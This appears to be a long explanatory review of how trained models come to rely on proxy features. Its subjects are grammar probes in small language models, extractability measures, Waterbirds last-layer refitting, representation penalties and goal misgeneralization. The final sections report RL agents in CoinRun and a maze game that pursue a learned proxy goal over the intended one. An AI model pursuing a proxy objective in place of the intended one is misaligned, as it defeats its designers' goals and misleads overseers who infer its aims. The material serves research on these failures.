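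The competition also included BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge in which a model has to give a higher probability to the acceptable sentence of a pair. Across the 13 models in the organisers' detailed results, greater knowledge of grammar went with a weaker preference for surface cues. The six models with the highest BLiMP scores averaged −0.14 on the ambiguous tasks, compared with −0.47 for the other seven. But BLiMP scores predicted little among the top six. All six scored between 84% and 87% on BLiMP, while their averages on the ambiguous tasks ranged from −0.37 to 0.24. RoBERTa-base had the highest BLiMP score of the six and the lowest average on the ambiguous tasks.

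Other work on small models also finds a gap between knowledge and preference. *Mini Minds* (2023) reports that two BabyLM competition entries had control scores above 0.9 on all but one feature and lower scores on the ambiguous tasks. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) examined cases in which children seem to learn the right grammatical rule from very little evidence. Building human-like learning biases into small language models improved their general command of grammar but not their generalisation in these cases. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), most models in the first BabyLM competition had negative MSGS scores, and the organisers dropped the tasks from later rounds.

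Averages over the six tasks hide how strongly the models favoured one feature over the other in individual tasks. Boot-BERT, another entry, scored 0.96 when the choice was between the form of the main verb and whether "the" came before "a", but −0.99 when the surface feature was whether the sentence contained "the". It almost always went by the grammar in the first task and almost never in the second. The grammatical feature was the same in both, so Boot-BERT's ability to recognise it cannot explain the difference, which must have something to do with the surface feature.

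### How easy each feature is to learn

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether a model's choice between the intended feature and a proxy depends on how easy one is to learn compared with the other. A known failure of BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa, motivated the study. After fine-tuning on pairs of sentences, BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with more than 90% accuracy. The labels also contradicted the word-overlap shortcut in 10% of the training pairs with overlapping words.

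To measure how easy a feature is to learn, they used minimum description length, or MDL, which *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) had adapted for probing. In MDL, a hypothetical sender and receiver have the same list of sentences and the same pretrained model, but only the sender knows which sentences have the feature. The sender must transmit these yes-or-no labels in as few bits as possible. The labels in a small first block take one bit each. Both sides then train the same classifier on that block and use it to predict the next one. If the classifier gave the correct label probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is close to zero when the classifier was confident and right. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end of the list. The total number of bits is the feature's description length, and a lower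 total means that the feature is easier to extract.

Suppose a classifier learns to predict two features, with 1,000 labels for each, and eventually predicts both with 99% confidence. If it guesses for the first 50 labels of one feature before reaching that confidence, encoding the labels takes about 64 bits. If it guesses for the first 500 labels of the other, encoding them takes about 507 bits. Both features would score the same on a test of final accuracy.

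Lovering and colleagues call the intended feature the target, *t*, and the proxy the spurious feature, *s*. Their measure of relative extractability is

MDL(*s*) / MDL(*t*),

which is above 1 when the intended feature is easier to extract than the proxy. They varied the evidence against the proxy by changing the share of training examples in which the proxy appeared without the intended feature. Their hypothesis was that the higher the ratio, the less of this evidence a model would need before it adopted the intended feature.

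They first trained a small network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The proxy was always whether the sequence contained a 2. In the easiest version, the intended feature was whether it contained a 1, and the ratio was about 1.26. Once disambiguating examples made up 0.1% of the training data (200 of 200,000), the network made no errors on test cases of that kind. In the hardest version, the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, and the ratio was about 0.001. The network kept following the proxy even when a large share of the training data contradicted it.

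That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network may have been barely able to learn the hard feature. The feature's description length was about 398,000 bits, while sending one bit per label would have taken 200,000. The researchers attribute the excess to classifiers overfitting the small early blocks.

The experiments with pretrained models avoid this problem. Lovering and colleagues wrote 20 sets of sentences, each pairing a rule of English grammar with a surface feature. In one set, the intended feature was that the verb agreed with its subject, and the proxy was that the noun just before the verb was singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. If "wound" becomes "wounds", only the proxy remains, and the sentence is ungrammatical. Other sets used words like "ever", which normally need a negative context, or sentences with a missing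 object, such as "I know what you recognized". BERT and T5, another pretrained language model, learned all 20 intended features with more than 99% accuracy when no proxy could stand in for them. Because the models could learn the intended feature in every set, that ability could not predict which feature they would use.

The evidence that they needed did vary. The researchers fine-tuned each model on sets of about 2,000 sentences, with disambiguating examples making up between 0% and 50%, and recorded the lowest share at which the model performed almost perfectly. They then calculated the rank correlation between this share and three measures of extractability:

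| Model | MDL of the intended feature | MDL of the proxy | Ratio, MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 |

A positive number in the first column means that models needed more evidence when the intended feature was harder to extract. The negative numbers in the last column mean that they needed less evidence when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the proxy. When the intended feature was much easier to extract than the proxy, the models adopted it without any disambiguating examples.

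The ratio predicts the required evidence better than the intended feature's extractability does. For RoBERTa and GPT-2, the intended feature's extractability predicts almost nothing, while the proxy's predicts nearly as well as the ratio. The choice of sentences may be part of the reason, since the intended feature's description length varied only about fivefold across BERT's 20 sets, while the proxy's varied much more widely. The intended feature's extractability might be a better predictor in a study that included both very hard and very easy intended features.

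The differences between models are less certain than the overall pattern. On the project's web page, Lovering and colleagues also report correlations between the ratio and each model's average test score: 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5. The correlation is in the predicted direction for every model on both measures, but the weakest is T5's on this measure and GPT-2's on the other.

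These results support a narrower claim than Hibbard's. A model's ability to learn the distinction its designers care about only weakly predicts whether it will use that distinction. How easily it learns the distinction compared with the proxy is a much better predictor, because that determines how much disambiguating evidence the designers must provide. As in the earlier worked example, a better representation of the intended feature should help only if the proxy does not become easier to learn by as much.

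### Whether relative ease is the cause

Lovering and colleagues point out that they did not show that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Unlike a typical probe, their measure of extractability requires retraining the whole model each time. They then fine-tuned the same kind of model on the same kinds of sentences to see which feature it used, so some of the correlation may arise because both procedures measure how fast the model learns from those sentences. The measure is useful for prediction either way. As a better test, they suggest first training a model on a different task to make one feature easier to extract, then checking whether this changes which feature it uses.

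*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) tests whether easy features dominate only because networks usually learn them first. The researchers trained a network on a hard feature until it had learned it, then introduced an easy one. This narrowed the gap between the two features, but the easy one still accounted for more of the variation in the network's activations. The result suggests that ease matters apart from the order of learning, although the experiment measured how much of the representation each feature took up, not which one the network followed when they conflicted.

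It is also unclear whether relative ease of extraction explains why more pretraining strengthened RoBERTa's preference for grammar. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) used description length to measure how easily a range of linguistic features could be extracted from RoBERTa models with different amounts of pretraining. Most of the improvement came within the first 100 million words, long before the preference for grammar appeared, somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion. However, one component of the description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the classifier itself, began to fall on many tasks only with large amounts of pretraining. Grammatical information may therefore have continued to become more accessible in a way that the total description length mostly didn't reflect.

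*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) offers a theoretical reason to expect pretraining to reduce a proxy's advantage. Suppose the proxy is a single word and the rest of the sentence contains the intended feature. During pretraining, the model learns to predict that word from the rest of the sentence when it is hidden. If the model can do this perfectly, a classifier can learn from the prediction as easily as from the word itself, so the proxy is no longer easier to learn than the intended feature. The argument applies to proxies that a model can predict from context, so it gives no reason to expect the same for a proxy like title case, which doesn't depend on the sentence's meaning.

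### Reinforcement learning

The experiments so far trained classifiers. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test with a model that learned by trial and error to earn a reward. This is closer to how developers train AI assistants. They used GPT-2 to continue film reviews, and a separate model judged how positive the text was. A positive continuation earned a high reward if the prompt had the intended feature, and a negative one did if it didn't. In one task, the intended feature was a high score out of ten at the start of the prompt, and the proxy was the word "review" after the score.

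Relative extractability again predicted how much evidence the model needed. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the proxy, GPT-2 earned a high reward on prompts that contained only the proxy, even without seeing any in training. At an extractability ratio of 0.65, proxy-only prompts had to make up 1% of its training prompts. This share rose to 5% at a ratio of 0.57 and 50% at 0.19. Similar patterns appeared in a larger version of GPT-2 and in a second set of tasks, which involved toxic text.

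These rewards are for prompts that contain only the proxy. Results were worse on prompts that contained only the intended feature. For most of the tasks with a hard intended feature, GPT-2 did not learn to respond to that feature alone, even with more evidence against the proxy. One explanation is that every training prompt with the intended feature also contained the proxy, so a rule that requires both features fits the data perfectly. The same rule would have passed Lovering and colleagues' tests on English sentences, which had no examples of the intended feature without the proxy. A model that passed those tests must have used the intended feature, but it may still have used the proxy as well.

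For the hardest task, Cruz and colleagues chose an intended feature that GPT-2 could hardly detect, an even number of spaces near the start of the prompt. When half of the training prompts contained only the proxy, the reward fell sharply even on prompts that had both features. They suggest that GPT-2 had learned to write negative reviews whatever the prompt. A model trained on evidence against a proxy can therefore end up with neither rule if the intended feature is too hard to learn.

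### Prompts and newer models

Users today usually describe a task in a prompt, sometimes with a few examples, and seldom fine-tune a model for it. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 examples whose labels fit either of two features, then tested the models on 1,200 cases in which the features disagreed. In one prompt, all the positive reviews were about films and all the negative ones were about restaurants, so the labels could stand for either sentiment or topic.

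The original GPT-3 and a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions both relied much more on sentiment than on features such as length or punctuation. They differed on tasks that required comparing two texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On these tasks, the original tended to use shallow features, such as whether the texts shared words, while the instruction-trained version used the feature that each dataset's creators intended. The two versions also had different pretraining data, so instruction training may not fully explain the difference.

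The instruction-trained version's preference worked against users who wanted the less usual feature. Given only ambiguous examples, it went by that feature in 30.5% of the test cases, averaged over all the tasks. An instruction that named the feature raised the figure to 54.7%, and examples that settled the ambiguity raised it to 51.6%. So although this version better matched what users usually intend, it often disregarded what a particular user wanted, even when the user had stated it. A written description can also help during training. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) proposes fine-tuning models with a description of the task when the examples fit several rules.

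Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested OLMo-2, a newer family of models trained on 3 trillion tokens, using grammar as the proxy. They fine-tuned models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts about people, places, organisations and creative works, such as which country a city is in. Each type of fact had its own sentence structure, but the wording was neutral, so any structure could have expressed any of the facts.

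Accuracy was between 92% and 94% when a test prompt used the structure that the model had seen with that type of fact, but only between 40% and 51% when the structure came from a different type of fact. Replacing key words with their opposites barely changed accuracy as long as the structure stayed the same. The largest model handled paraphrases of familiar prompts much better than the smallest, with 84% accuracy compared with 53%, but its accuracy fell by 54 percentage points when the structure was unfamiliar, compared with 51 for the smallest. Greater size improved the models' command of language but did not reduce their reliance on the proxy.

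Results varied more among models that the researchers had not fine-tuned themselves. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, switching to an unfamiliar structure reduced OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 61% to 46%, but reduced the accuracy of Meta's Llama-4-Maverick only from 84% to 81%. Llama-4-Maverick is much larger, but it was also trained on different data, so comparing these two models cannot separate the effects of size and training data.

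## Birds and their backgrounds in image classifiers

The experiments on grammar mostly leave open whether a model that relied on the word "the" failed to detect the verb's form, or detected it but gave it too little weight. Researchers can separate these explanations more easily in an image classifier by replacing its last layer and keeping the earlier layers unchanged.

Such experiments usually use Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019). Each image is a photographed bird placed on a photographed background, and the classifier has to decide whether the bird is a landbird or a waterbird. In the standard training set of 4,795 images, 4,555 show a landbird on land or a waterbird on water, and only 240 show a bird on the wrong background. The bird is the intended feature, the background is the proxy, and the 240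 mismatched images are disambiguating examples.

Average accuracy is a poor measure here because a rule that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right. Researchers therefore sort the test images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and report the classifier's accuracy on its worst group, called worst-group accuracy. The background rule scores zero on this measure. Random guessing scores about 50%, so a classifier that scores well below 50% is making systematic mistakes in at least one group.

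### The same ability with different results

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started with ResNet-50, a common image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained copies of it on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. They trained a fourth copy on birds against plain grey. Then they tested every copy both on natural backgrounds and on grey, where only the bird could guide the answer:

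| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, natural backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The first three networks were almost equally good at telling the birds apart on a grey background, but their worst-group accuracy on natural backgrounds ranged from 91.9% to 38.4%. Their ability to distinguish the birds alone therefore did not predict how well they would do when the background didn't match the bird. The networks differed in how often the bird and background had matched in training.

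A worst-group accuracy of about 75% doesn't prove that a network has learned to use the background as a cue. The grey-only network never saw a natural background in its Waterbirds training, so it could not have learned there that water goes with waterbirds, yet it did hardly better than the network trained on 95% matching images. Unfamiliar scenery can evidently cause errors too. The 38.4% score is harder to attribute to unfamiliar scenery, because it is lower than guessing would give.

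Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a duck adds 2 points in favour of "waterbird" and a forest adds 3 points in favour of "landbird". The network calls a duck in a forest a landbird. If the forest is replaced with plain grey, only the duck's 2 points remain, and the same network correctly calls it a waterbird.

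### Refitting the last layer

ResNet-50's earlier layers turn each picture into 2,048 numbers, its features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. The researchers' procedure, which they call deep feature reweighting, changes only those weights:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced images.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and compute the features of a small new set of images with equal numbers from all four groups.
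3. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one that predicts the bird from those features.
4. Test the frozen layers and the new last layer together.

With about 500 balanced images, this raised worst-group accuracy on standard Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, where the background is good evidence about the bird, so a classifier loses some average accuracy when it stops using the background.

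The frozen layers compute the same features before and after the refit, and the new layer, like the projection fitted to CLIP's output, cannot add information. Those features must therefore have already contained the information about the bird, in a form that a linear layer could use. Only the linear layer's weights changed, so the old ones caused most of the errors on the worst group.

The new last layer is in effect a linear probe for the type of bird. Probes can detect information that a network doesn't use, but this matters less here because the probe replaces the network's last layer, so its output becomes the network's prediction.

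Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether the network had learned about birds from the balanced images or before it saw them. When they retrained all the layers from scratch on those images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. There were enough balanced images to choose weights for existing features, but far too few to learn the features themselves.

The benefit of refitting depends, however, on the balance of its images. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of mismatched to matched images separately for the first training and for the refit, while holding the amount of data constant. Refitting clearly beat ordinary training only when its images were better balanced than those used in the first training. Its accuracy also closely followed that of a network trained from the start on images with the same balance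 as the refit images, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds. Refitting is a way to use disambiguating examples with little computation, and these examples serve the same purpose here as the handful of unambiguous sentences did for RoBERTa.

### Where the bird features came from

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network with no mismatched images, and its worst-group accuracy was 31.9%. Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised this to 89.9%, which seems to show that a network will learn the intended feature even when nothing in training requires it.

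But most of the features the refit needed were probably present before the network was trained on Waterbirds. Fitting a last layer to the features of an ImageNet network with no Waterbirds training gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. Waterbirds has too few images to teach a network much about birds, and a network trained only on the standard Waterbirds data had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9% before refitting and 53.9% after, hardly better than guessing.

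The same paper includes CelebA, a larger set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the proxy is gender, since only 1% of the training images show blond men. A network with no pretraining went from 39.8% to 85.0% after refitting, while ImageNet features alone gave 73.1%. The network must have learned much of its ability to recognise hair colour from the unbalanced photographs, so pretraining is not always the main source of that ability.

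Better pretrained features can make refitting work better. *$A^2$* (2026) tested DINOv2, a family of vision models that learn from unlabelled images. After a refit with balanced groups, a version with 21 million parameters reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds, and one with 86 million reached 94.0%. People had supplied the examples that settled which feature to use, so the larger model's higher accuracy doesn't show that it would have relied on the bird without them.

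### When the intended feature is missing

If a network starts with no useful features and the proxy always agrees with the label, refitting may find little to recover. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, explain why with a calculation. Let *r* be the share of training examples on which the proxy gives the right label, and suppose that the network has so far learned only the proxy. The best it can do is to give probability *r* to the label the proxy indicates. Its error is then 1 − *r* on the examples where the proxy is right, and *r* on the others. The average error is

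*r*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)*r* = 2*r*(1 − *r*).

This remaining error is what drives the network to learn the intended feature. Without a useful proxy, the network would start by giving each label a probability of one half, for an average error of 1/2. The proxy therefore multiplies the training signal for the intended feature by

4*r*(1 − *r*).

At *r* = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the signal is 19% of its normal strength. At 0.99 it is 4%, and at 1 it vanishes. Qiu and colleagues found that a network trained on artificial data still eventually learned the intended feature at 0.99 when it had an unlimited supply of new examples. When data was limited, slower learning led to worse final results. They also found that largely separate groups of neurons learned the two features, and that refitting worked by reducing the weight on the neurons that had learned the proxy.

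The calculation assumes that the network fully learns the proxy before it learns anything else, which real networks need not do. But an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues fits this extreme case. They stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or a truck, and trained networks with no pretraining to name the vehicle. When the digit matched the vehicle 99% of the time, refitting identified the vehicle almost as accurately as a network trained on vehicles alone. When the digit always matched, worst-group accuracy was zero before refitting, and refitting did about as well as it did on a network trained only to recognise the digits, where it reached 61.4%. The network's features were apparently no better for telling cars from trucks than those of the digit-trained network.

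*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) used similar pictures with four classes. One digit always appeared with an automobile or a cat, and the other with a truck or a dog. During training, the network could use the digit to narrow the answer to two classes and needed the photograph only to tell a vehicle from an animal. When Du combined digits and photographs freely, accuracy was 49.24%. Refitting the last layer raised it to 68.12%, but a network trained on the photographs alone reached 87.75%, so the refit made up only about half the difference.

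Even before refitting, the network put 96.83% of the pictures in the right broad category, vehicle or animal. Among those pictures, it chose the right vehicle or animal only 51% of the time, which rose to 70% after refitting, compared with 89% for the network trained on photographs. The network had learned to tell vehicles from animals, which the digit did not reveal, but it had learned much less about which vehicle or animal a picture showed, which the digit always revealed, or at least had kept less of that information in its final features.

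Intended features can also suffer when the training labels are unreliable. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed a two-layer linear network in which neither feature matches the labels perfectly. If *a*² is the variance of the noise between the intended feature and the label, and *b*² is the variance of the noise in the proxy, the rule that fits the training data best puts a share

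*b*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

of its weight on the intended feature. If the proxy is nine times as noisy, that share is 90%. If the intended feature is nine times as noisy, it is 10%. A network with few features learns a mixture in roughly these proportions, and the last layer then has to work with the mixture. To make up for a small share of the intended feature it must scale the mixture up, which amplifies the proxy as well. Ye and colleagues prove that refitting comes close to the best possible error when the intended feature is much less noisy than the proxy, and can fall far short when it is much noisier.

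Researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the birds in the Waterbirds dataset to test how label errors affect the features a network learns. With correct labels, training on Waterbirds and then refitting gave a worst-group accuracy 1.81 percentage points higher than refitting the ImageNet features directly. With 10% of the labels wrong, it was 5.5 points lower. Training on Waterbirds began to reduce accuracy when about 6% of the labels were wrong, just above the 5% of training images whose background didn't match the bird. Beyond that point, the background predicted the training labels better than the bird did, and training left the network with worse features for recognising birds than it had started with.

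### Reliable features and easy ones

Standard Waterbirds is a favourable case on this account because the bird predicts the label better than the background does, yet ordinary training still gives the background too much weight. Hermann and colleagues, who used artificial data to separate how reliable a feature is from how available it is, tested the same idea on these pictures. They kept the bird 99% reliable, varied the reliability of the background, and compared a smaller network, ResNet-18, with the best possible classifier for each mixture. As the background became more reliable, the network's accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much more than the best classifier's did, so reliability alone could not account for the weight the network gave to the background.

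They then made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or taking away its colour. Each change improved accuracy on mismatched pictures. In a simpler test, the network classified pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, and it could rely on the larger shape even when the smaller one predicted the class more reliably. Networks may rely on backgrounds simply because they fill so much of the picture. As with relative extractability in language models, the result depends on how easy the intended feature is to use compared with the proxy.

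A pretrained network can evidently rely too heavily on either the bird or the background when the two always match in training. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, training ResNet-50 to classify the background, with the bird as a proxy that always matched it. Worst-group accuracy was 36.1%, about as low as in the original task, although the network could identify backgrounds well when no bird was present.

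### Specifying what the network may rely on

Refitting requires labelled pictures in which bird and background disagree. Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire tried to do without such pictures in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). They distinguish two kinds of rule that developers might want a model to follow. A rule about expression limits what appears in the model's outputs or internal activations, while a rule about reliance limits what its decisions depend on. For example, a model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender but should not base its score on it. Conversely, a model that refuses a harmful request has to rely on recognising the harm, while expressing nothing harmful in its answer. In this discussion, using a distinction means relying on it in this sense.

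The rule for Waterbirds was meant to restrict reliance, so the network could still represent the background as long as its answer did not depend on it. The training set was a custom version of the data, with 2,066 birds whose backgrounds always matched their type. To show how DINOv2 represents the background, 64 other birds were each pictured on both land and water. Because the bird is the same in both pictures, the average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction that corresponds to the background. This step used no labels for the type of bird.

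They then added a penalty to the ordinary training loss. Let *z* be the activation for a picture, *s*(*z*) the score the network computes from it, and **v** the background direction, scaled to length 1. The simplest version of the training objective is

task loss + λ × average of (∇*s*(*z*) · **v**)².

The term in brackets measures how fast the score changes when the activation moves slightly in the background direction. Squaring it penalises this dependence whether the score rises or falls, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Other versions replace the small movement with a larger change, such as swapping in the background component from another picture. Because training alters the activations, the researchers recalculated the background direction every 100 steps.

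Ordinary training of the whole DINOv2 network gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6% on new birds, each shown on both backgrounds. The penalties raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the version. With some of the penalties, the original background direction still detected the background almost perfectly after training, so those networks still represented the background but relied on it much less. The most accurate versions also made the background harder to detect.

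The earlier worked example shows why a penalty can replace a disambiguating example. Every rule with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fitted the ambiguous data, where w₁ was the weight on the proxy. With an added penalty of λw₁², (0, 1) is the only one of these rules with zero penalty, and it is the rule that the conflicting example selected. Fel and colleagues prove a general version for linear scores. They show that if some rule fits the data as well as possible without using the penalised direction, training with the penalty will select such a rule. The result doesn't extend automatically to a deep network whose activations change during training, which is why the experiment was needed.

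People, not DINOv2, decided that the background was the unwanted feature, and they made pairs of pictures that differed only in the background. As with Yudkowsky's photographs of tanks, someone who wanted to detect the background could use the same pictures and penalise the direction for the type of bird instead. The penalty also covers only the features that someone has thought to name. If the waterbirds in the training set had also been photographed in brighter light, the network might still have used brightness to classify them, even with a penalty on the background direction.

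## The coin and the end of the level in game-playing agents

A classifier that relies on the background only mislabels a bird, but an agent that learns the wrong objective can use all its skill to pursue it over many actions. In goal misgeneralization, a trained agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using agents that learned to play simple video games by trial and error.

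### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and other hazards to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a few routes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the hazards, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

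The layouts varied widely, so the agents learned to play well on new levels, but the coin's position did not vary. Going right and going to the coin therefore earned the same reward in every training level. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents missed the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced the misses further. An agent that ignored those coins would have lost at most 2% of its reward, so a slight advantage for the intended goal was enough to change what the agents learned. A similarly small share of disambiguating sentences changed which feature RoBERTa followed.

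*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) builds on this sensitivity to rare levels by training agents on the levels where they fall furthest short of the best possible score. The disambiguating levels then come up more often, which reduces goal misgeneralization but does not eliminate it.

In a maze game, the agent is a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. Agents that had always found the cheese in the top-right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed at random inside a square region at the corner, between 1 and 16 squares on a side. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. When the region is small, the cheese is often slightly away from the corner but always close to it, so an agent can head for the corner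 and look for the cheese only at the end. Training on many mazes like this seems to have helped less than training on a few levels with the coin placed anywhere, although the comparison is between two different games.

In another version of the maze, training rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, and the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It could evidently tell the two objects apart, and it followed colour rather than shape. That choice was consistent with the training reward. The researchers count it as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to collect lines.

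In the keys-and-chests game, the agent collects keys, uses one to open each chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys it already had, which were shown in the corner of the screen. Collecting keys was an imperfect proxy for opening chests in training, but it was a good strategy because keys were scarce. The agent also picked up keys more often than it earned rewards, which may have made collecting them an easier goal to learn.

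### Losing the skill or pursuing the wrong goal

An agent that scores badly in a new situation may simply have lost its skill. To separate the two kinds of failure, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the route *τ* that it takes. The first treats the route as the work of an agent pursuing some reward *R*. The other treats it as the output of a device, which follows a fixed rule *d* for reacting to what it observes:

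P(*τ* | agent) = Σ P(*τ* | *R*) P(*R*), summed over possible rewards,

P(*τ* | device) = Σ P(*τ* | *d*) P(*d*), summed over possible rules.

The researchers assign each reward a probability P(*R*) and each rule a probability P(*d*) before seeing the route. They define an agent's goal as misgeneralized if the agent earns little reward in the new situation but its routes are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation.

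They checked the definition on routes they had scripted on a 20-by-20 grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the routes that went directly to the goal's position before it moved, and 0.067 for routes that wandered at random unless they crossed a memorised path. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so the judgement that CoinRun agents pursue the wrong goal is based on observing their behaviour.

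*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning would be enough to make it do so. An agent that could not see a coin in the middle of a level might still run purposefully to the end. This agent would meet the first definition, but it would meet the second only if it could quickly learn to get the coin. So CoinRun is a clear case of an agent failing to use an ability only if the agent could perceive the moved coin.

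### What the value estimates showed

The agents in these games have two outputs. The actor chooses the next move, and the critic estimates how much reward is to come. The critic guides the actor's training, but the actor alone determines what the agent does. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

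The actor and critic had also learned different proxies. When the researchers let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level, the critic's value estimate was typically highest just before the wall, where the coin had always been in training. But the actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. Someone inferring the agent's objective from its value estimates would have wrongly concluded that the objective was to reach the wall.

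### Whether the agents could perceive the coin

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with a fixed coin "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". One of their results suggests that the agents noticed it to some extent. They calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, which it could collect only by bumping into it. Even the agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed the visible coin less often than this. The visible coin affected their movements, though they may not have recognised it as the object that had earned them a reward.

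Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had already examined a CoinRun network trained for about 2 billion time steps with the coin at the end of the level. It failed about one level in 200. The researchers summarised the activity of a middle layer as a small set of features, then identified which parts of the screen activated each feature most. One feature responded to coins, and others to saws, walls and the edges of platforms. The critic's estimated chance of success also responded to what looked like a coin, jumping from 95% to 98% when the network misclassified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as one.

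To test whether the agent relied on such features, the researchers edited the network's weights to stop it from detecting saws. The share of levels it failed because of saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. The unedited network failed 32.20% of levels because of saws when the researchers made them invisible, so the edited network must still have been detecting saws in some other way. They made a similar edit for enemies moving left, but not for coins.

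This network had a feature that responded to coins, yet it also ran past the coin in levels where the coin was not at the end. The feature may, however, have depended on the coin's surroundings. Every coin in training stood at the end of the level, so a feature for "coin by the end wall" would have worked just as well as a feature for coins in general. The shape that the network mistook for a coin was also next to a wall. The CoinRun results therefore do not show how much of the failure was due to perception and how much to the learned objective.

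### Moving the cheese inside the network

The maze agents provide clearer evidence. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023) studied a network that Langosco's team had trained with the cheese in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes and went to the corner in many of the others.

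Three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the mouse's choice even after the researchers accounted for path length, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby drew the mouse towards it. On this evidence, the network had learned at least two goals, and the maze determined which one it pursued.

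About halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of the screen. The researchers inspected them and found 11 that were active at the cheese's location. They then replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze, a form of activation patching. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore influenced the move mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carried some other information that affected it.

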